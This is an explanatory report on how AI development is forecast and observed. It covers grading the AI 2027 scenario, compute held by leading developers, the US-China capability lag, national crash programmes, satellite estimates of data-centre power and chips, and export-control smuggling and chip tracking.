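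A forecast can be wrong by its deadline and still be fairly close. In 2024 one forecaster gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. If the proof stands, a Millennium Prize problem was solved less than a year after the forecast's deadline, with a different company's model.

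### AI 2027 against events

The most detailed forecast to be graded so far is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. Lifland said in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and they didn't present every detail as the most likely outcome. The scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

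The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Results varied widely between measures. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion by October, whereas the scenario had put such valuations in June. One of the graders has since commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue is now further ahead and valuation is about on track.

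Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI software research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that, at the time, METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. After lowering their starting estimate, the authors put the speedup at the end of 2025 at roughly the level they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

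The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. The authors first averaged within categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute and would otherwise have dominated. The median of all the individual predictions would have been 84%. The choice of method affects any dates revised using the grade. At 65% of the expected pace, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 become 51 and the scenario ends in mid-2029, whereas at 84% they become 39 and it ends in mid-2028. Grouping by category is reasonable, but an outside grader would have been better placed to make that choice.

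Many of the scenario's descriptive predictions were correct, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few consumers would use them. The scenario overestimated the leader's advantage, putting rivals three to nine months behind, when the top American companies turned out to be at most two months apart.

One of AI 2027's next predictions may be impossible to grade, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons that long. Under its authors' model, AI 2027's pace implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours in March. Reaching 120 hours by December would have required doubling roughly every two months, about twice as fast as recent estimates, so the forecast was probably far too high.

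### From next year's scores to the arrival of AGI

Accuracy on short-range questions has so far been little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Their disagreement may have little to do with test scores because, as Epoch AI points out, two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for real work.

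Short-range forecasters also get feedback, which Armstrong and Sotala considered one of the most important conditions for expert skill. A person who forecasts benchmarks can make dozens of predictions a year and learn from the errors. Forecasts of when AGI will first arrive can be checked against only one event. If it comes in 2030, that alone won't show whether a forecaster who gave that year a 5% chance was well calibrated.

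It may not be clear whether AGI has arrived. The tournament asked whether AGI would exist by 2030, and the question would resolve according to whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it did. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Relying on one philosopher is a strange way to define a technological milestone, but the alternatives are awkward too. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, marks several of its most important questions as possibly unresolvable, including how long AI would take to go from automating 15% of labour to 60%. For others it proposes that a "resolution council" make a subjective judgement.

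An impressive individual record can be partly luck. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote a remarkably good account in 2021 of the next five years. He expected American limits on chip exports in 2024 and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. The record is good, though this assessment comes from a blog whose author contributed to AI 2027. But if 100 people each guess at five even-odds questions, about three will get all five right by chance, and readers will remember those three. Kokotajlo's record deserves some weight, but less than it would if someone had picked him out in 2021, before the outcomes were known.

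Agreement between forecasts isn't strong evidence that they are accurate, because many of them come from the same few people and the same data. Cotra, who wrote the best-known compute-based forecast, came third in the AI Digest survey, and the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's analysis of that survey.

### Which signals to trust

Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a strong signal, arguing that these trends follow from the economics of hardware. They also consider investment and scaling laws informative, but they rate specific arrival dates as a weak signal.

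The record mostly supports AI forecasts. An Astral Codex Ten retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on both spending and computing power per dollar, and with more or less foreseeing the boom in data centres. The post itself, in which the AI 2027 forecasters grade their own predictions, also found compute growth mostly on pace, although they weren't sure about the largest training run.

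But an accurate forecast of compute doesn't guarantee an accurate date. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but according to the retrospective, the real rate was 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. She had said she was least sure of this assumption, and the error in it, together with some smaller errors in the same direction, was enough to make her estimated date inaccurate.

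Armstrong and Sotala had suggested why this might happen. They thought people could predict progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, much better than progress that needs a new insight. Building data centres is mostly grind. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Financial forecasts have been less dependable than compute forecasts. Forecasters anticipated the spending on chips but underestimated AI companies' revenue by half over a single year. Forecasts of test scores have also been mixed, with large errors in the 2022 tournament and small ones in most of the 2025 survey. The low rating for forecasts of specific dates is harder to confirm because most of the dates haven't arrived. But the AI Futures Project's large revisions, first later and then earlier, suggest that it is risky for governments to schedule measures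 by such dates.

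## Who could build it, and how soon could others follow?

About five companies, all American or American-owned, have the computing power to lead AI development. Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind. Both statements rest on measurements that leave a lot out but are much better than the lists that came before them.

### Early counts of AGI projects

The earliest lists covered projects whose stated goal was to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) searched technical surveys, the field's journal and conference proceedings, two online lists and Google, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added the code-sharing site GitHub, the company database Crunchbase and reader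 suggestions to these sources, and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

Almost all of this apparent growth came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their new methods to 2017, they found 70 projects for that year.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, even without evidence of technical progress. They left out teams working only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, unless the teams declared AGI as their aim, because there were too many to survey. They included OpenAI and DeepMind because both had declared that aim, but would have left out a company with the same chips and staff that never mentioned AGI.

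The survey ranked projects by staff numbers. Two of the four largest were academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Switzerland, neither of which has produced a frontier model. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew that a project's capacity mattered more than its size, but capacity depends on talent, money, computing power and management, and projects rarely publish those details. They found only nine projects with military connections and no large government project. Since they relied on open sources, mostly in English, they could easily have missed a secret project.

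### The companies with the most compute

Developers' computing power is a better guide to who could build advanced AI than their declared intentions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, converting every type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
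|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other uses. OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. But even an exact figure would not show how much a company could put into one training run. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers.

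The company with the most compute does not always have the best model. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Yet in November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

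OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed.

More companies could therefore start a frontier project than currently run one. Amazon and Microsoft have the chips and their own AI laboratories, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the laboratories as much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. The five developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, at most about 40% of the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put that total above 15 million in January 2026. Much of the rest runs advertising,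 search and products for cloud customers, and its owners could redirect some of it.

Figures by country are much weaker. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a slide from the Japanese bank MUFG, cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and gives the United States about 75% of frontier AI compute, China 15% and the European Union less than 5%. MUFG does not say whether it assigned chips to countries by owner or by location. The two can differ considerably because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Epoch AI tracks owners rather than locations, and its estimate for China excludes smuggled chips.

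### Models above a compute threshold

Some laws place duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, so researchers have tried to count those models. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the 33.

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision. Where developers published too little, it often estimated compute from a model's test scores. For models whose training compute was known, this method was wrong by an average factor of 2.2. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

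Four of the 33 models came from Chinese developers: one from ByteDance, one from Huawei and two from Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. The list does not include DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed investors around the world in January 2025. A regulator who watched only the listed developers would have overlooked DeepSeek, the Chinese company that worried American investors most.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided this share between large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023.

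| Training compute | Models by end of 2026 (90% interval) | Models by end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts roughly agree for 2027, but both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so any gaps in it affect both. Kumar and Manning's method did well when they tested it on 2020–2023, but they had fitted it to data that included those years.

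A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep buying more compute. If regulators instead covered every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning expect that about 15 models would qualify each year through 2028. The number of companies may be smaller, since one company can easily release several models in a year.

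### Fewer leaders, more followers

If training costs keep growing at their recent pace, only developers with enormous revenue or very patient investors can stay in the lead. This casts doubt on Kumar and Manning's assumption that more companies would start competing at the largest scale.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency let more developers afford any given capability each year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that developers with large budgets also benefit, since they can use the same improvements to push further ahead.

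Suppose a leader builds a model with a dangerous ability and a follower has only a hundredth of the compute. If the follower's budget stays the same, it must wait for the compute requirement to fall a hundredfold:

waiting time in years = log(100) / log(annual gain in efficiency)

At a threefold gain a year, this takes about 4.2 years, and at a sixfold gain, about 2.6 years. If the follower's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the times fall to about 2.3 and 1.7 years. The calculation assumes that the follower gets new methods as soon as anyone else does, which is optimistic if the leading companies keep their best ideas secret.

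The leader will have a better model by then, but a model that can help design a pathogen can do so whether or not a better one exists. A government worried about this needs to watch the growing number of followers, while one worried about who reaches AGI first can concentrate on the few leaders.

### The United States and China

China's lag behind the United States is the time a Chinese developer takes to reach a capability that an American developer already has. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the standards agency NIST, has published the most careful public estimate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

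In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then placed it on a common scale with other models, much as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher. That gap means about 12 times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

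DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only about two months, because it had reported results from different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek might have tuned its model to the public tests, or the private ones might require skills it had neglected. In either case, CAISI's tests are the better evidence, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and developers could not have trained on the private ones.

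Later estimates measure different things, so they differ more than they first appear to. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap had fallen to a record low. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

| Estimate | Reported gap | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | Unreleased models |
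| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | 3–6 months | Models whose developers keep the weights private |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026, in The Business Times | 3% on the LiveBench test | How long it takes to close the gap |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 months | Every model except GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026, in Tom's Hardware | 47 points against 65 | How long it takes to close the gap |

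The 3% gap is between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one test, and it may understate the difference because the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released new models.

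The most plausible range for the lag in 2026 is six to eight months, which also fits the difference in compute. If China has a fifth as much compute as the United States, as MUFG's figures imply, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, China needs about seven months to reach the present American level. At 30-fold growth, it needs just under six. The match could be a coincidence, since this calculation compares whole countries rather than their leading projects and leaves out what Chinese developers learn from American models.

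Tighter American rules may since have increased the lag. Chinese developers rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Commerce Department restricted this. Reuters, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that Zhipu AI had postponed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware suggests a lag of up to nine months, but this is a journalist's estimate. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which would make it less vulnerable to such rules.

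Some American leaders treat the lag as time to spare. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. It might last longer, because followers who learn from the leader also slow down when the leader does. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer, without which a better estimate of the lag won't settle whether to slow down.

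### Three ways to shorten the lag

When a developer publishes its model's weights, the parameters adjusted during training, followers can skip the training. CAISI, for example, ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips. Anyone who can afford to do the same has a model about eight months behind the frontier without needing researchers. They can also train it further for their own purposes. Building a better model from scratch would still take many more chips and skilled people, so open release spreads existing abilities much faster than it creates new leaders.

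If the weights are private, a follower can still use distillation, which means sending the model large numbers of questions through ordinary customer accounts and training its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said Chinese developers had aggressively distilled American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of China's progress depends on distillation, so it is hard to predict how much the lag would grow if American companies stopped it.

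Developers are trying to prevent distillation. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against it, and some developers now hide the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which would otherwise show imitators how it reached its conclusions. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with these obstacles. Distillation through customer accounts also can't begin until the original developer gives customers access. If companies keep their best models for internal use, the lag between developers' best models may therefore be longer than the lag between their public ones.

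Theft has no such limit, because a model's weights are computer files, and a spy who copied them from inside a company could take a model that no customer had ever used. The lag for that model would fall to almost nothing, whatever the thief had spent on chips. The thief would still need enough hardware to run it, and would not necessarily learn how to build its successor. Every estimate in the table above implicitly assumes that no such theft has happened.

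### When could a state launch a crash programme?

A government could also try to overtake the companies, or another country, with a sudden and very expensive national effort. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked when such an effort could succeed, and argued that money alone would not be enough. In their example, even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into parts that engineers could solve. By 1942 scientists did know, so the Manhattan Project could spend more money to finish sooner.

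Levin and Maas called this later stage the "runway". They proposed six signs that AI research had reached it:

- Researchers agree on a list of smaller problems that together would produce AGI.
- They can predict how much progress a given amount of compute, data or other resources will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare individual insights.
- Several teams can work on different approaches at once.
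- Experiments give quick results.
- Companies and governments with inside knowledge begin to act as if AGI were within reach, for instance by seeking far larger budgets.

The evidence on these signs is mixed. Scaling laws let developers predict some of the benefits of extra compute, and equipment clearly matters a great deal. But researchers still disagree about how far compute can replace research staff, and just over half of respondents to the Cybernews poll thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, a crash programme could spend heavily and still fail. Levin and Maas cite the US defence research agency DARPA as a precedent. From 1983 to 1993, it spent about $100 million a year on what we would now call AGI, with a very primitive idea of what it required.

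Companies' behaviour has changed most. Levin and Maas thought a crash programme would take about 0.4% of American GDP, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did at their peaks. That was about $80 billion a year, which they considered beyond the private sector. No AI laboratory was then receiving even several billion dollars a year, which they took as evidence that AGI was not yet within reach. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. By Levin and Maas's test, companies are now acting as if AGI is within reach, although their investors may expect to make money from products well short of AGI.

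So a government can no longer take the lead just by spending $80 billion. Levin and Maas also defined a crash programme as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which today would mean spending at least $500 billion a year on compute alone. A government might do better by combining existing chips. If the US government had pooled the compute of all five leading developers at the end of 2025, the joint project would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so the company could have expected to reach that level alone in about 11 months.

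China could gain more from pooling. MUFG's estimate of China's share, 15 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents, comes to about 2.3 million, or roughly 1.3 times what OpenAI used. If that estimate is approximately right, a Chinese national project could have had as much compute as the largest American company, despite China's fivefold disadvantage overall. In practice, the project would have had to take chips from Chinese businesses and make different types of chip at scattered sites work together, so its usable total would have been smaller.

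In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The American measures described above are meant instead to slow Chinese developers, through restrictions on rented chips and warnings about distillation, and to measure their progress, through CAISI's tests.

Levin and Maas feared that governments might start a large AGI project because of what they believed about each other. If officials in one country conclude that a large enough effort could achieve AGI, they will assume that their rivals can reach the same conclusion. They may then start at once to avoid coming second, even if they are unsure that the science is ready. An observer might notice a sudden nationalist turn in research policy or unexplained public money going to AI companies, but could not tell from these signs whether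 the government had judged the science correctly.

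## What can be seen of a project from outside?

Outsiders can find many of the world's largest AI data centres. They can estimate the electrical capacity of these sites fairly well and the number of chips inside more roughly, but they can see almost nothing of what those chips are doing. This is a serious limitation because a government usually cares more about the model a company is training than about the building.

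### The open sources

Large AI data centres are easy to spot. They produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof, in rows of box-shaped units with fans on top. Most sites also have a line of backup generators and a substation that connects them to the electricity grid. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but rarely has all three.

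Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation compiles its public database of such sites. Its analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and found large buildings there that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear land or finish a roof. The analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less to count cooling fans.

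The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an observer who notices the land being cleared may have a year or more of warning. Permit applications can give earlier warning, because companies file them before they build. In the United States, a site with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the planned buildings and the owner's name. The generators' total capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power demand, but it increasingly understates demand at the largest AI sites. Plans also change, and many authorities don't publish permits online.

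Companies disclose a good deal about their projects. Crusoe, which develops data centres, published the power capacity and number of chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Company accounts are more useful for estimating how much capacity a company has added in total. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, including the building, so a company that spent $19 billion on AI data centres could have added about half a gigawatt. The accounts wouldn't show where it was built, and the cost per gigawatt is an average that ignores discounts on chips, local wages and tax breaks.

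Chip sales provide a check on the other evidence, since every data centre has to get its chips from somewhere. But The Decoder notes that Epoch AI has to estimate sales from financial reports and analysts' figures. Job advertisements and research papers are weaker evidence. A burst of advertisements for chip engineers suggests that a company is expanding, but doesn't show whether it filled the posts. Papers show only what some researchers were doing months ago.

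### From cooling towers to chips in Omaha

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how analysts estimate the number of chips from a picture. On one building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It had already used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a formula relating their visible features to their cooling capacity. For this building, the formula gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW).

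The analysts checked the result against a permit, which put the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the standard industry conversion, every three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove 211.7 MW. The analysts' estimate was less than 1% below that figure.

The method is usually less accurate than that. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or double what the formula predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The formula's results fell between 77% and 118% of other reference values, but Epoch AI had adjusted the formula to fit those values, so the comparison overstates its accuracy. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

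The next step is to work out how much electricity the computing equipment uses, which analysts call IT power. The cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so IT power is somewhat lower than cooling capacity:

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

A Google facility typically draws up to 1.2 times its IT power in total, and its cooling capacity lies between its IT power and that total. The building's IT power should therefore be between 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW for the whole site as of September 2026.

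Analysts then divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the memory, networking and other equipment around it:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

If each chip drew one kilowatt, 237 MW would supply about 136,000 of them. The analysts rarely know which chips a building contains, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before it opened. For Omaha, they assume a mix of four types of Google's own chips with the combined computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100s. If the power estimate were off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, that error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 142,000 to 279,000.

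A wrong guess about the chips could cause an even larger error. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 1.7 times as much IT power by the third quarter of 2028, but 4.5 times as much computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who measured a site's power supply accurately but assumed the wrong generation of chips could still badly misjudge its computing power.

Misreading the image can cause errors just as large. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Such mistakes are easier to catch with several independent sources. For Abilene, the analysts had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center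 Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has published its calculations but not detailed instructions for reading the images, which makes its work harder for others to repeat. SemiAnalysis, a research company, has a similar model but sells access to it.

### A Chinese site seen from above

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia where builders started clearing land in October 2023. The analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025, because its cooling tower fans had left smears of colour in the image, a sign that they were turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building but none above a second one, where a crane was still standing. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the site to 170 MW and the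 equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

Some of the evidence came from local officials, who announced that another building had passed a completion step in September. The analysts allowed three months for Huawei to install the servers, which gave an opening date in late December. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on an assumption about installation time that no image can confirm.

Horinger has 18% as much IT power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis but only 7% as much computing power, because its Huawei chips do less computation per watt. Comparing only their electricity would therefore overestimate the Chinese site's relative computing power by more than a factor of two. Estimates differ even for Colossus 2, one of the best-documented sites in the world. Epoch AI's data-centre page lists it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while its trends dashboard lists 1.5 million.

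### How much the public datasets cover

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to list the world's AI computing sites systematically. It identified 501 leading systems from 2019 to 2025 through web searches, existing lists and company announcements. It estimated that its full dataset, which also included older systems, covered about 10% of the performance of all AI chips ever made and about 15% of the largest companies' stocks of chips. Coverage was better for the most important systems, with the dataset including about half of those that developers had used for the 25 largest training runs.

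Satellite images have since improved coverage considerably. In September 2026 Epoch AI covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

If the database leaves out 54% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, it is missing about 8 million, more than four times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Much of this capacity is probably in well-known companies' smaller data centres. Epoch AI says sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount, and it mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also covers the United States much better than other countries. Amazon's standard buildings are also difficult to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without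 any obvious cooling equipment outside.

Developers' demand for compute makes their projects easier to observe. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a project that needs a site of record size is likely to attract attention. Dispersed or concealed computing is less likely to be noticed. Public data can therefore support a claim that a known company is building a very large site, but not that nobody else is.

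### What a building doesn't reveal

Suppose Google used 40% of the Omaha site's peak speed for one training run, in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI thinks most frontier runs use. By the usual training-compute formula, the run could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a week. Google could also use the site that week to answer customers' questions or run small experiments. The image would look much the same in all three cases, with the fans running.

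Outsiders often don't know who uses a site either, because the rental terms for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are often secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns both the chips and DeepMind. When several customers share a site, outsiders may not know how much each one uses. They could therefore have an accurate figure for every building and still be wrong about which project has the most compute.

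Results are even harder to infer. The size of a training run is a poor guide to the finished model's capabilities, as GPT-5 showed, and outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

| Claim about a project | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| A large site exists and has reached a certain stage of construction | Confirm it from images |
| A particular company owns the site | Usually confirm it from permits or company statements |
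| The site has a certain electrical capacity | Estimate it, usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| The site holds a certain number of chips | Estimate it, less reliably |
| A particular developer uses the site | Confirm it if the companies have said so, otherwise guess |
| A developer has a certain amount of compute in total | Estimate it, with a wide margin of error |
| The chips are training a model rather than serving customers | Almost nothing, without inside information |
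| A current training run has reached a certain size | Almost nothing until the developer discloses it |
| An unreleased model has a dangerous ability | Almost nothing without access to the model |

### Chips diverted past export controls

Estimates of a country's compute also depend on how many chips are smuggled in. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. These chips would have supplied about 10% of China's capacity for training models and 6% of its capacity for running them. The higher estimates he cites for these shares are 40% and 30%.

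If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a country that lost 10% of its training compute would fall about two weeks behind, and one that lost 40% would fall about ten weeks behind. For China as a whole, smuggling may therefore matter less than its prominence in American politics suggests, although an individual project that relied on smuggled chips could lose much more. The figures are two years old, and the global number of chips has grown greatly since.

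Court cases show that investigators suspect large-scale smuggling. The US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of this reveals the total amount smuggled, because nobody knows what share of it investigators find.

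Congress may soon require exporters to make advanced chips easier to trace. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the department choose between several mechanisms, including location checks and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and that inspections reveal little if the operator knows when they will happen. She is right, although the department could make them random.

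In one kind of location check, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so the chip is probably much closer. This check could show whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

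In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale, that operators could falsify or disable the signals, and that the tracking system would itself attract hackers. Nvidia may have been less pessimistic in private. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, the company told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Some of Hoefer's doubts would apply less to a timed reply, which is harder to fake than a position reported by the chip, as long as no other device can answer for the chip.

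His point about context is harder to answer. Knowing that a chip is in Singapore doesn't show whether it is serving an American company or a Chinese one. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department responded to this problem with a licensing rule. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The fifth-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is in Malaysia.

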